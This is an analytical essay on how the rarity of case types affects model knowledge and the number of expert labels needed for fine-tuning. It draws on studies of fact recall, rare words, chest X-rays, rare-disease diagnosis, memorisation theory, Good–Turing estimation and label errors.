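Current models have far fewer than 10¹⁵ parameters, yet the best of them have stored most of the rare facts on Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in two ways on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as recalled only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of those questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first show at a certain club rather than where the band played it.

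GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer without "thinking", which here means generating intermediate text before the answer. Calderon and colleagues measured rarity by page views. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where the failures were concentrated.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the most-viewed fifth |
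|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with thinking, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The smaller models seem to have stored fewer facts because of their size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to store 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter model failed to store 23%. The larger models still had trouble recalling the facts they had stored. An organisation that fine-tunes a small open-weight model to save money may therefore have problems with both storage and recall.

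If a model has stored what it needs to recognise a rare type but can't readily recall it, a few labelled examples may be enough to make that knowledge usable. This is a reasonable guess from Calderon and colleagues' results, but they didn't fine-tune any models.

The reversed questions resemble much expert work. A medical textbook usually names a disease and then lists its signs, but a doctor has to work from the signs to the name. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Turning thinking on reduced that gap to two points. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the models. A screening prompt that lists the rare types by name might help for the same reason, since the model would only have to recognise the right one.

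Part of the apparent progress on rare facts may come from an easier test. Other websites have probably repeated the facts on little-viewed Wikipedia pages, whereas some of the questions in the 2023 study had only about ten relevant documents. A test built from Wikipedia also can't show how a model would handle case types that are missing from public text, so the results don't establish that frontier models now know nearly everything rare.

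*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of specialist knowledge, comes closer to what an expert might need. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident. In November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67%, apparently on the same questions. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, and the same model leads on the revised set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), with 68%.

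That is fast progress, but the leading model still fails on about a third of the questions, and models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer rather than decline to answer. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, around two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher net score, 54, and gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right. It must therefore have answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and mostly declined to answer the rest.

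Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon would have the lower expected loss wherever a wrong answer is much worse than handing the question to a person. Both results are for difficult questions, which may not test rare facts. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert should be able to answer and that many models got wrong, but they didn't measure how often the answers appear in training text.

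### Rare words and small models

Experiments with small models show more clearly how the number of examples affects learning, because researchers can count every word in the training text. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models trained on either 10 million or 100 million words. Each test paired a sentence that used a word correctly with a faulty version, made by swapping in another word or the wrong form of the same word. A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

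Accuracy was 21 points lower on the rarest words than on the most frequent ones for models trained on 10 million words, and 16 points lower for models trained on 100 million. On the tests of meaning alone, the gaps were 32 and 29 points. The overall score averages the results across frequency groups, so rare words count as much as common ones. An average over ordinary running text would have hidden most of the gap.

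Accuracy stayed well above 50% even for words that appeared only once in training. Models trained on the larger text also did better on rare words that appeared equally often in both texts. Learning from the rest of the text evidently makes each example of a rare word more useful. If this also holds for fine-tuning, a strong pretrained model should need fewer examples of a rare case type than a weak one. However, these models had at most about 150 million parameters, and the effect could be larger or smaller in models thousands of times bigger.

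Models also differed much more on rare words than on common ones. On the tests of meaning, the gap between the best and worst model trained on 100 million words was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most frequent. An organisation that compares models only on routine reports could easily conclude that two are equally good when one is much better on serious reports.

### Rare findings on chest X-rays

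Most expert judgements are harder than recalling a fact or recognising a word. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with two AI systems on 79 possible findings in chest X-rays, some common and some very rare. They wanted to test what they call the long-tail hypothesis, that people will stay useful even in jobs that consist of prediction because they can learn about rare cases from a few examples.

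One of the systems, CheXpert, learned from 224,316 labelled X-rays and can detect only the 12 findings that the labels covered. The other, CheXzero, learned from more than 377,000 X-rays paired with radiologists' routine reports. Nobody had to label the findings separately, and CheXzero can score any finding that someone can describe in words.

Agarwal and colleagues used the judgements of 227 radiologists on 324 cases from Stanford's hospital. They measured performance by concordance, the probability that a radiologist or system ranks two patients by risk in the same order as a panel of chest specialists. Perfect concordance is 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

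On the 12 findings that CheXpert and CheXzero both cover, radiologists and CheXpert did worse when a finding was rarer. CheXpert's performance fell most, especially for findings with a prevalence below 2%. CheXzero's performance varied less, and it did better than the radiologists on both common and rare findings. Across all 79 findings, average concordance was 0.67 for CheXzero and 0.58 for the radiologists.

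CheXpert's results also show how much averaging over case types can change the assessment of a model. It had the best score, 0.72, on the 12 findings with labels. The other 67 are rarer, but together they make up more than 40% of the positive findings. Agarwal and colleagues gave CheXpert 0.5 on each, the score for guessing, and its average over all 79 findings fell below 0.54.

CheXzero's coverage of rare findings is probably the most useful result for a team planning labels. That coverage came from reports radiologists had already written, whereas CheXpert's labels covered only 12 findings. An organisation with years of old case notes may have a similar resource.

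The comparison with people is less convincing. For 45 of the 79 findings, the panel gave no patient a better than even chance of having the finding. On these, concordance mostly measures whether a radiologist agrees with the panel about which of two unlikely cases is slightly more likely. This may explain why qualified radiologists scored only a little better than guessing. Agarwal and colleagues also report that some of their conclusions change if they instead measure how far each judgement is from the panel's average.

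Ranking patients correctly also isn't enough to decide what to do with them. With the costs in the screening example, escalating a report is worthwhile whenever its chance of being serious is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. To apply that rule, a model would have to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance fairly reliably, which it may not be able to do even if its ranking is accurate.

### Rare diseases in patient records

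Diagnosing a rare disease from a patient's records means picking one disease out of thousands, often with much irrelevant information in the records. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on hospital notes, which are messier than the published case studies most earlier tests used. Medical students confirmed that each of 145 patients had a rare disease. Software then extracted each patient's signs and symptoms from the notes, about 128 on average, and five open-weight models had to use that list to name the ten most likely rare diseases.

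The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed the right disease 40% of the time and ranked it first 20% of the time. The models did better on patients whose symptoms closely matched the standard description of the disease. This is worrying for rare types in general, because an unusual form of a rare disease is even rarer.

OpenBioLLM 70B, a model fine-tuned for medicine, included the right disease only 26% of the time. Eiz AlDin and colleagues see this as a sign that medical fine-tuning doesn't necessarily help with rare diseases. But OpenBioLLM is based on Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from improvements between Llama 3 and Llama 3.3.

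The list format may account for some of the low scores. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RaDaR, a model for diagnosing rare diseases, and tested it at several hospitals. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, its five suggestions included the right disease for 67% of patients when it had their full written records, but only 35% when it had just a list of signs and symptoms. At two other hospitals, its score fell from 73% to 29% and from 84% to 56%. Much of what a specialist would use seems to be in the wording, order and context of the notes. Labelling teams that shorten each case to a list of features to save the experts' time may lose some of that information.

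RaDaR is also one of the few examples of fine-tuning aimed directly at rare cases. Chen and colleagues trained an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 cases invented by language models. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning for the training examples. The main test had 12,938 cases covering 3,727 diseases. They capped the number of cases per disease, so the result is closer to an average over case types than a result from a random sample would be.

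When the test cases contained only early, vague signs, RaDaR included the right disease in its top five 42.5% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the general model gpt-oss-120b and 35.5% for DeepSeek-R1. When the case descriptions included decisive evidence, RaDaR reached 70.3%. On the early-signs test, its lead over the next-best model was only about one percentage point for diseases that affect one to five people in 10,000, but 6.9 points for diseases that affect around one person in a million. Training on rare cases therefore seems to have helped most with the rarest diseases, which the general models had presumably learned least about.

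RaDaR's gain over a general model is still small given its roughly 154,000 training cases. The real case reports average only about 13 per disease in the test. If a disease had three or fewer reports, all of them went into the test, so RaDaR must have relied on invented cases, related diseases or what it had learned in pretraining.

Even at this level of accuracy, the model helped doctors. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 84 physicians to diagnose cases using internet search, either alone or with RaDaR, and 76 finished. Physicians with RaDaR were 21 percentage points more accurate. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from the specialised training, because nobody in the trial used a general model without that training.

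Neither disease benchmark included the leading commercial models, so it is hard to say how far those models have closed the gap on rare diagnoses. Newer models recall obscure facts better, which suggests that they should do better than the open-weight models tested. But diagnosis also depends on ranking the right disease above others with similar symptoms, and better recall may help less with that.

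Chen and colleagues also applied RaDaR to the past records of 113 patients, one visit at a time, and let it suggest up to ten diseases at each visit. In 61% of cases, its suggestions included the right disease before the patient's doctors first recorded suspecting it. All 113 patients turned out to have a rare disease. Most patients in an ordinary clinic do not, and investigating wrong suggestions for them would add to the model's expected loss.

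## Why rare cases multiply the number of labels

Experts who label reports in the order they arrive have no control over which case types they see. If a model needs t examples of a type before it handles that type well, and the type has prevalence p, the number of reports the experts must label is about

n = t / p

If a model needs ten serious examples and one report in 1,000 is serious, experts have to label about 10,000 reports, of which about 9,990 will be routine. For a type that makes up a fifth of all reports, they have to label only about 50 to find ten examples. Both types may be equally easy to learn, in which case the whole difference comes from how rare the serious reports are.

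### Allowing for bad luck

The formula gives an average, and a real sample can fall short of it. The chance that n labelled reports include no example of a type is (1 − p)ⁿ. Experts who label 1,000 reports will see one serious report on average, but there is a 37% chance that they will see none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p labels, or 3,000 in this case. An organisation that stopped at 500 labels, by which point Je and Raffel's models had made most of their average gain, would have a 61% chance of training its model without any serious reports.

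Luck still matters when the model needs several examples. A sample of 10,000 reports contains ten serious ones on average, but the chance of getting at least ten is only 54%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 15,700 labels.

| Prevalence of the type | Labels for a 95% chance of at least one example | Labels for ten examples on average | Labels for a 95% chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
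| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,570 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 15,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 157,000 |

At 30 reports an hour, 15,700 labels would take one expert about 13 weeks of full-time work. The last row is hardly practical, because with 100,000 reports a year, the experts would have to label every report for more than a year and a half, which is the work the organisation wanted the model to do.

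Having many rare types raises the number of labels further, but only modestly, because the same sample can cover all of them. Suppose there are 100 types, each with a prevalence of one in 1,000. After 3,000 labels, about five types will still be missing, and the chance that all 100 have appeared is below 1%. It takes about 7,600 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing every type at least once, and about 23,700 to have the same chance of seeing every type at least ten times. Covering 100 types once takes about two and a half times as many labels as covering one. Rarity has a larger effect, since covering a type that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as many labels.

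Splitting a type into finer ones requires many more labels, because each new type is rarer. If the serious reports come in ten equally common forms that the model must learn separately, each form has a prevalence of one in 10,000. A 95% chance of seeing all ten at least once then requires about 53,000 labels, compared with 3,000 when the serious reports counted as a single type.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

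The same relation can explain the shape of a whole learning curve. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask why the average loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, even though individual abilities sometimes appear suddenly. They suppose that a task consists of many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned each one or not.

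Their theory ranks the skills from the most to the least used. The share of cases that call for the skill at rank k is:

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The term ζ(α+1) only makes the shares add up to 1. The exponent α controls how fast they fall. At α = 1, the tenth skill is 100 times rarer than the first, and the top ten skills cover 94% of cases. At α = 0.4, the tenth is 25 times rarer than the first, and the top ten cover 69% of cases, leaving 31% to the long tail of rarer skills.

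Suppose that each skill takes t examples to learn. A training set of D examples contains about D × pₖ examples of skill k, so the network learns every skill for which this number is at least t. The last skill it learns, at rank n, is the one for which D × pₙ = t, or D = t/pₙ. Because the shares fall as a power of the rank, the number of skills learned grows as:

n ∝ (D/t)^(1/(α+1))

The remaining errors come from cases that need a skill beyond rank n. Adding up the shares of those cases gives an excess loss, meaning the loss above what the network would have if it had learned everything, that falls as n^−α. Substituting for n gives:

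excess loss ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

Halving the excess loss therefore multiplies the data by 2^((α+1)/α). That is 4 times at α = 1 and about 11 times at α = 0.4. At α = 1, the network has to learn twice as many skills to halve the excess loss, and the last of those skills is four times rarer, so it takes four times as many examples to meet it often enough. With t set to ten, the numbers are:

| Skills learned (α = 1) | Labels needed | Cases that call for an unlearned skill |
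|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 6,600 | 3.0% |
| 40 | 26,000 | 1.5% |
| 80 | 105,000 | 0.8% |

The first halving takes about 5,000 extra labels and the last takes about 79,000, even though it improves the result on fewer than one case in 100. Stopping early would be reasonable judging by average performance, but the later labels are worth more than they appear on the curve if the rare skills prevent serious mistakes.

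To test whether networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input was a string of ones and zeros. One part of the string identified the subtask, and the rest contained 100 digits. For each subtask, the network had to learn from examples which three of these digits mattered and predict whether their sum was odd or even. Subtask frequencies followed the formula with α = 0.4. The team trained small networks on sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

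The network made no visible progress on a subtask until the training set reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. It generally learned the more common subtasks first. Averaged over all 500 subtasks, these sudden improvements formed a smooth curve. The number of subtasks learned grew with the training set at about the predicted rate. But when α was small, the loss fell considerably faster than predicted, perhaps because the team stopped each run at its lowest test loss, before the network had finished learning some subtasks. The factor of 11 is therefore theoretical, and the true factor in this experiment was probably lower.

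### From the toy task to real text

It's less clear that predicting real text depends on separate skills. Michaud and colleagues examined the predictions of a family of language models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at a certain model size, as the theory suggests, but on most it improved gradually over several sizes. Predicting those tokens may require several skills at once, or there may be no discrete skills. The team says its riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. It also doubts that skills are independent, since some presumably build on others.

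The team tried to measure the frequencies of skills directly. It took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradient directions, assuming these relied on the same skill. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory implied −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but isn't strong support for it.

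A later study of real text is more encouraging. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens of text, a limited amount, and compared several formulas for predicting the loss. The usual formula, the Chinchilla law, sums separate penalties for a small model and for little data. Its typical error was 0.027. A formula derived from the quantization model, in which model size and data jointly limit how many skills a model can learn, had an error of 0.013 with one fewer number to fit. A version with a softer transition between the two limits had an error of 0.008.

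In that last version, the excess loss of a very large model is proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.125, so halving it would take 2⁸, or 256, times as much text. This figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast for fine-tuning, because an organisation's reports are far less varied than web text and so probably have a much shorter tail. The figure also depends on a long extrapolation, since the formula puts the lowest possible loss at 0.31, while the largest model actually had a loss of 3.35 on 100 million tokens. A good fit to the total loss can't show that skills are discrete, because similar curves also follow from theories based on smooth properties of the data.

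Rarity affects training time differently from how it affects the number of labels needed. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two artificial tasks, one of which appeared ten times less often than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn. The common task dominated the weight updates at first, and once the network had learned it, progress on the rare task became rapid. The strength of this effect depends on the training algorithm. In a simplified version of the problem, learning time with plain gradient descent rose roughly in proportion to rarity.

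An organisation with three serious reports can afford the computing to train a model on them many times, but repetition won't teach the model signs that don't appear in those reports.

### What a single example is worth

A sample from a long-tailed distribution will contain many types of case only once. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman proved that a model that treats these single examples as outliers, instead of learning from them, can lose a good deal of accuracy.

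His basic setting assumes that the right answer for each type is hard to work out from the other types, so the model has to memorise it. A model has memorised an example's label if it gives the right label after training on that example, but would probably have got it wrong if that one example had been missing. The model has rough information about how prevalences are spread overall, but not about the prevalence of any particular type.

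A variation on one of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. Suppose half of all reports belong to 500 occasional types, each with a prevalence of one in 1,000, and the other half belong to 500,000 freak types, each with a prevalence of one in a million. A random sample of 1,000 reports will contain about 184 occasional types exactly once and about 500 freak types exactly once. Learning a freak type helps with only one future report in a million, while learning an occasional type helps with one in 1,000. But all 684 types appear once, so their frequency in the sample can't show which will recur. A model that ignored all these examples would lose what it could have learned about the 184 occasional types, which account for about 18% of future reports.

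The theorem puts a price on each of these examples. In the simplest case, for a sample of n examples:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + m₁ × (expected number of single examples the model fails to learn)

m₁ = average of p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ / average of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The averages are over the possible prevalences p, and m₁ is the expected prevalence of a type that has appeared exactly once. In the example above, m₁ is about 0.00027, so the model's expected error rises by 0.027 percentage points for each example that is the only one of its type and that the model fails to learn. Each increase is small, but there are 684 such examples.

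Feldman also calculated a more realistic case with 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type. If there are ten equally common answers to choose from, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a model that fails to learn these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. With two possible answers, the lowest achievable error is 8.5%, and the model's error is 4 points higher.

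The loss depends on having enough types with a prevalence of around 1/n, which is common enough that a type seen once is likely to turn up again. If every type were either much more common or much rarer than that, a model would lose almost nothing by disregarding single examples. This might be true of a caseload with a few dozen routine types and some very rare ones, but it usually isn't true of specialist work with a long tail.

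Later experiments by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang on image collections provide some support for this. They identified the examples whose labels a network had memorised. Some were mislabelled or outliers, and others were correctly labelled but atypical. Removing the memorised examples from the training set made the network significantly less accurate. In some cases, removing a single unusual training image caused the network to misclassify a similar-looking, unusual test image.

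Experts can do better than the theorem allows, because they know more about a report than how often it has appeared. A specialist may recognise a report as a known danger that turns up every few months, or as a form that someone filled in as a joke. A team can easily lose this information if the experts record only a verdict. In their survey of memorisation research, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers often treat valid but unusual cases as noise. Training methods that discourage memorisation, for example to protect privacy, can then suppress both the unusual cases and the noise. A short note from the expert on each odd report would help a team keep the valid cases and remove the errors.

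### Estimating what the sample has missed

Single examples also make it possible to estimate how many future cases will belong to types that are absent from the sample. The Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

share of future cases from unseen types ≈ N₁ / n

Here N₁ is the number of types with exactly one example, and n is the number of labelled cases. The estimate works because a type's chance of appearing exactly once is closely related to its chance of not appearing at all. If p is the probability that a case belongs to a given type, the expected share of cases from unseen types is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ, summed over all types. The expected number of types with one example is Σ np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost identical to the first sum.

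Feldman calculates the lowest error a model can achieve when 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type. About 17% of future cases should then come from types that the sample missed, and the model can only guess at those. With ten equally common answers, it will guess wrong nine times out of ten, which gives an overall error of about 15%. With two, it will guess wrong half the time, which gives 8.5%. In both versions, all of the error comes from types the model has never seen.

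Suppose the organisation labels 2,000 reports and finds 60 types with exactly one example. The estimate is then 3%, or 3,000 reports a year of types that nobody has labelled. If it labels another 2,000 reports and 80 types now have exactly one example, the estimate falls to 2%. The organisation could track this figure to estimate how much of the caseload its labels still miss, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

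To use the estimate, the experts have to record the type of each report as well as the verdict. They also have to decide how finely to divide the types, and finer divisions produce more single examples and a higher estimate. The estimate assumes that the sample is random and that future reports will resemble past ones, so it does not account for a new kind of fraud that begins next year.

The estimate also doesn't show which types are missing or how much they matter. The missing 3% might all be harmless, or it might include the type the organisation cares about most. Even an estimate of zero doesn't rule out missing types. A type that makes up one in 1,000 cases has a 14% chance of not appearing in 2,000 labelled examples, however well the sample covers everything else.

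### What pretraining changes

These calculations leave open how large t is, so they don't show that rare cases are hopeless. Feldman's basic setting assumes that a model can't readily infer the answer for one type from the others, and Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill needs the same number of examples. Neither assumption suits a pretrained model, which has already learned a lot about some rare types and almost nothing about others.

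The relation n = t/p still holds, but t can differ greatly between types of the same prevalence. At one in 1,000, a type that needs two examples takes about 2,000 labels, and a type that needs 50 takes about 50,000. If the model already handles the type correctly, t is zero and training on it requires no labels. For most projects, t is probably more uncertain than p, because an organisation can estimate prevalence from its records, but the number of examples a model needs depends on what it learned in pretraining, which is hard to know without testing the model on real cases. The results of Algayres and colleagues on words that appeared only once in training suggest that this number can be very small.

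A model may know about a type of case without knowing how the organisation judges it. For example, it may recognise a description of a rare side effect but not know that the company escalates it only when the patient is in hospital. The number of labels needed to teach this depends on how general the rule is. If the company escalates every side effect in hospital patients, the model can learn the rule from common side effects and apply it to rare ones. If the rare side effect has its own rule, the model can learn it only from examples of that side effect or from a written instruction.

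Training on common cases can also make a model worse at less familiar ones. In the legal experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, further training on one court's decisions undid part of the model's gain on another court's. Training on a random sample in which 999 of 1,000 reports are routine may carry a similar risk, although those experiments didn't test rare types.

### Learning rare cases from their parts

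Transfer is most promising when a rare case combines parts that the model can learn separately. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies this mathematically in a simple setting where a few features are common, most are rare, and the right answer is a weighted sum of the features present in a case.

Zhou and colleagues proved that when rare features are rare enough, most examples contain at most one of them. A model can learn the weights of the common features from many examples, and then find the weight of a rare feature from a single example, provided that no other unknown feature appears in it. A diner can work out the price of one item on a restaurant bill in the same way if they know the prices of all the others. The model can then handle combinations of rare features it has never seen together. The possible error on such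 a combination grows with the number of rare features in it and with the amount of noise in the labels.

The team then tested whether image networks could predict the sum of three handwritten digits, each shown in a separate picture. In the training data, the digit 0 appeared more than 77,000 times and 8 appeared fewer than 1,000 times, while the team varied the number of 9s. Every test example included a 9, usually in a combination that was absent from training. Networks that processed each picture separately before combining the results did well, but a network that mixed the three pictures from its first layer did much worse.

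In a harder version, the team added ten unfamiliar characters, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and showed each one once in training. Each test example contained two of them. The networks that processed pictures separately had a test loss of 0.14 to 0.18, while the mixing network had a loss of about 23. The low loss is striking after a single example of each character, but the test reused the same images. Recognising a familiar picture in a new combination is easier than recognising a new case of a rare type.

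A model may need far fewer labels if it can learn the parts of a rare case separately. Suppose one report in 1,000 is serious, and each serious report combines one of ten incidents with one of ten aggravating circumstances, with all 100 combinations equally common. Each combination then appears in one report in 100,000, so collecting ten examples of each would take about a million labels. If the model can learn incidents and circumstances separately, it needs only ten examples of each part. Each part appears in one serious report in ten, or one report in 10,000 overall, so this would take about 100,000 labels. If the same parts also appear in routine reports, so that one report in 200 contains any given part, about 2,000 labels may be enough.

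Learning about the parts of a case separately works only if they mean the same thing together as they do apart. For example, two medicines may each be safe but dangerous when taken together. A model can't learn this from reports about either medicine alone, however many there are, so it needs examples of the combination unless it learned about the interaction in pretraining. Expert work contains many such exceptions, and people often consult experts because of them.

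It is also uncertain how well the findings of Zhou and colleagues apply to language models. Their proof covers only linear models, and their experiments used small networks. A language model reads a whole report at once, as the mixing network did with its three pictures, but pretraining has given it a lot of practice at telling the parts of a text apart. It will probably combine parts much better than the mixing network did, but only a test on the task in question would show how much better.

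Training settings also matter. When Zhou and colleagues applied strong weight decay, which holds the weights close to zero and so discourages memorisation, the networks still fitted nearly all their training data. But on new combinations of the ten rare characters, the loss of the simplest network rose from 0.18 to 2.87. Xu and colleagues found that strong weight decay helped a lot on average when they trained language models repeatedly on a small amount of text. For one model, it cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a team that chooses training settings by average performance could end up with a model that has learned little from its few rare examples.

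Memorising can also do harm, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If an expert mislabels the only example of a rare part, a model that memorises the label may repeat the mistake in every combination that includes that part.

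## Expert disagreement, label errors and tacit judgement

The coverage calculations assume that every label is right. In practice, some labels are wrong, and qualified people disagree on some cases. A model can tolerate a good deal of error and disagreement on common types of case, but it may have only a few labels to learn from on a rare type. Experts make fewer mistakes than other labellers but have little time, so a team has to decide where it needs them.

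### Judgement that experts can't fully explain

Much professional judgement is tacit, meaning that people exercise it reliably without being able to state the rule they follow. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before being able to name the signs. Non-experts can label well if someone can tell them what to look for, but experts can't put tacit judgement into a labelling guide or a prompt. They can still apply it to individual cases, and a model can learn from their labels.

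The Bridgewater study that Thinking Machines published tests this idea directly. Three of its six tasks are to judge whether an article is relevant to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, and whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. The fourth is to decide whether a research document is pure boilerplate or also analyses a specific issue, and to identify the page on which that analysis ends. The last two are to find where the boilerplate begins in a document or an email.

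Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they decide. The firm's experts wrote instructions that raised the accuracy of general models from about 50% to the mid-70s, and in doing so they also changed some of the questions. For articles, they replaced two labels with three (relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, irrelevant), because news of a small share offering is financial but too minor for an investor who follows whole economies. Automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise accuracy further, so the best general model reached 78.2%, short of the 80% that investors expect from a system they can trust.

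The team first bought training labels from vendors who used non-experts. Models trained on these labels did poorly, and when the team read the models' written reasoning, it found that the labels were often wrong. Having experts redo all of them would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the non-expert labels, ran it on the same examples, and sent experts only those where the model's answer differed from the label. The team then used the corrected set to train Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and tested the result on separate cases.

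| Qwen3-235B | Accuracy, all six tasks | F1, classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| After standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% | 89.0% |
| After the full training recipe | 84.7% | 93.0% |

The final model made 30% fewer mistakes than the best general model and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Better labels alone can't explain the gain in accuracy, because the model did worse than the best general model when trained with the standard method. The team made three main changes to that method, and leaving out any one of them cut accuracy to between 72% and 75%.

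The evidence for tacit judgement is also less clear than it looks from the headline figures. Standard training had already raised the F1 score for classification by 34 points. The full recipe added only four more, but it raised accuracy over all six tasks by another 11. Much of the later gain may therefore have come from locating boilerplate, which depends partly on conventions that an expert could probably write down, such as whether a disclaimer counts.

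Thinking Machines doesn't report how many labels the team used, how many of them experts rechecked, how large the test set was or how often the experts agreed with one another. It also gives no final accuracy for a model trained on the uncorrected labels. The study therefore can't show how many expert labels such a project needs, or how much the corrections contributed to accuracy. It suggests that experts don't need to label every example from scratch, since non-experts supplied the first version of every label.

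### Errors that the model has learned

Experts can save most of their time by checking only the examples where a model's prediction differs from the non-expert label. Suppose non-experts label 10,000 reports and get 1,000 wrong. The predictions of a model trained on these labels might differ from 70% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. Experts would then read 1,150 reports, 700 with wrong labels and 450 with right ones, and correcting the wrong labels would cut the error rate from 10% to 3%.

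The other 300 errors stay in the training set because the model has learned to agree with them. A model that had memorised all its training data would agree with every label, so the experts would have nothing to check. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026, *REALM*) fine-tuned a model on science questions with many deliberately wrong labels. Its accuracy on new questions fell from 42.3% to 40.1% with longer training, as it memorised more of the errors.

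A team can reduce this problem by training on four-fifths of the labels, checking the model on the remaining fifth, and rotating until it has checked them all. Careless slips are easier to catch this way, because the model can learn the right answer from similar cases. The check doesn't help with mistakes that the labellers share, so it is weakest where non-experts lack the knowledge needed to label correctly. If non-experts always mistake one form of serious report for routine, the model will learn the same mistake, and the experts will never see those reports.

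*ACT as Human* (2025) found a similar weakness in a system where models both labelled the data and flagged labels for people to review. The flagging model missed some errors, so even when people reviewed as many labels as there were errors, the final model did slightly worse than it could have. Adding 10% more reviews nearly eliminated the shortfall on four of six data sets and reduced it on the other two. An organisation could use some of the extra reviews to check a random sample of the labels that nobody contested. In the example above, a sample of 200 would contain about seven errors, enough for a rough estimate of how many remain, but probably no serious reports.

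### One wrong label among three

A single wrong label has little effect on a type with 3,000 examples but a large effect on a type with three. If the model can't tell the examples of a type apart, training moves its probabilities towards the proportions of the labels, so with one wrong label it would give the right answer a probability of 99.97% in the first case and 67% in the second. The mislabelled example may also be the only one that shows a particular sign, in which case the model learns to associate that sign with the wrong answer.

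Suppose instead that each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. A type with 3,000 examples will have about 300 wrong labels, but the 2,700 or so right ones will outweigh them. A type with three examples has a 73% chance of having no wrong labels and about a 3% chance of having mostly wrong ones. With only one example, there is a 10% chance that everything the model learns from it is wrong. A wrong label may have less effect if the model already learned about the type in pretraining, but otherwise the labelled examples are its only source of information about that type.

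Mistakes on common cases can do even more damage to a rare type. In a random sample of 10,000 reports, about ten are serious. If labellers wrongly mark one routine report in 200 as serious, they add about 50 false examples, so five-sixths of the "serious" examples will be routine reports, even though the labellers are at least 99.4% accurate overall. This mistake is easy to fix, because an expert has to recheck only the 60 or so reports marked as serious. Finding serious reports that someone marked as routine is much harder, because the expert has to search more than 9,900 reports.

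### How often specialists agree

Experts can correct labels only where they agree on what is correct. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on HealthBench, a large collection of AI answers to health questions. The physicians decided whether an answer met a given criterion, such as sending an emergency to hospital. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

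Few of these splits came from unusually strict or lenient physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. A physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes both differences in answer quality and inconsistent judging, so it doesn't measure how much disagreement comes from hard cases.

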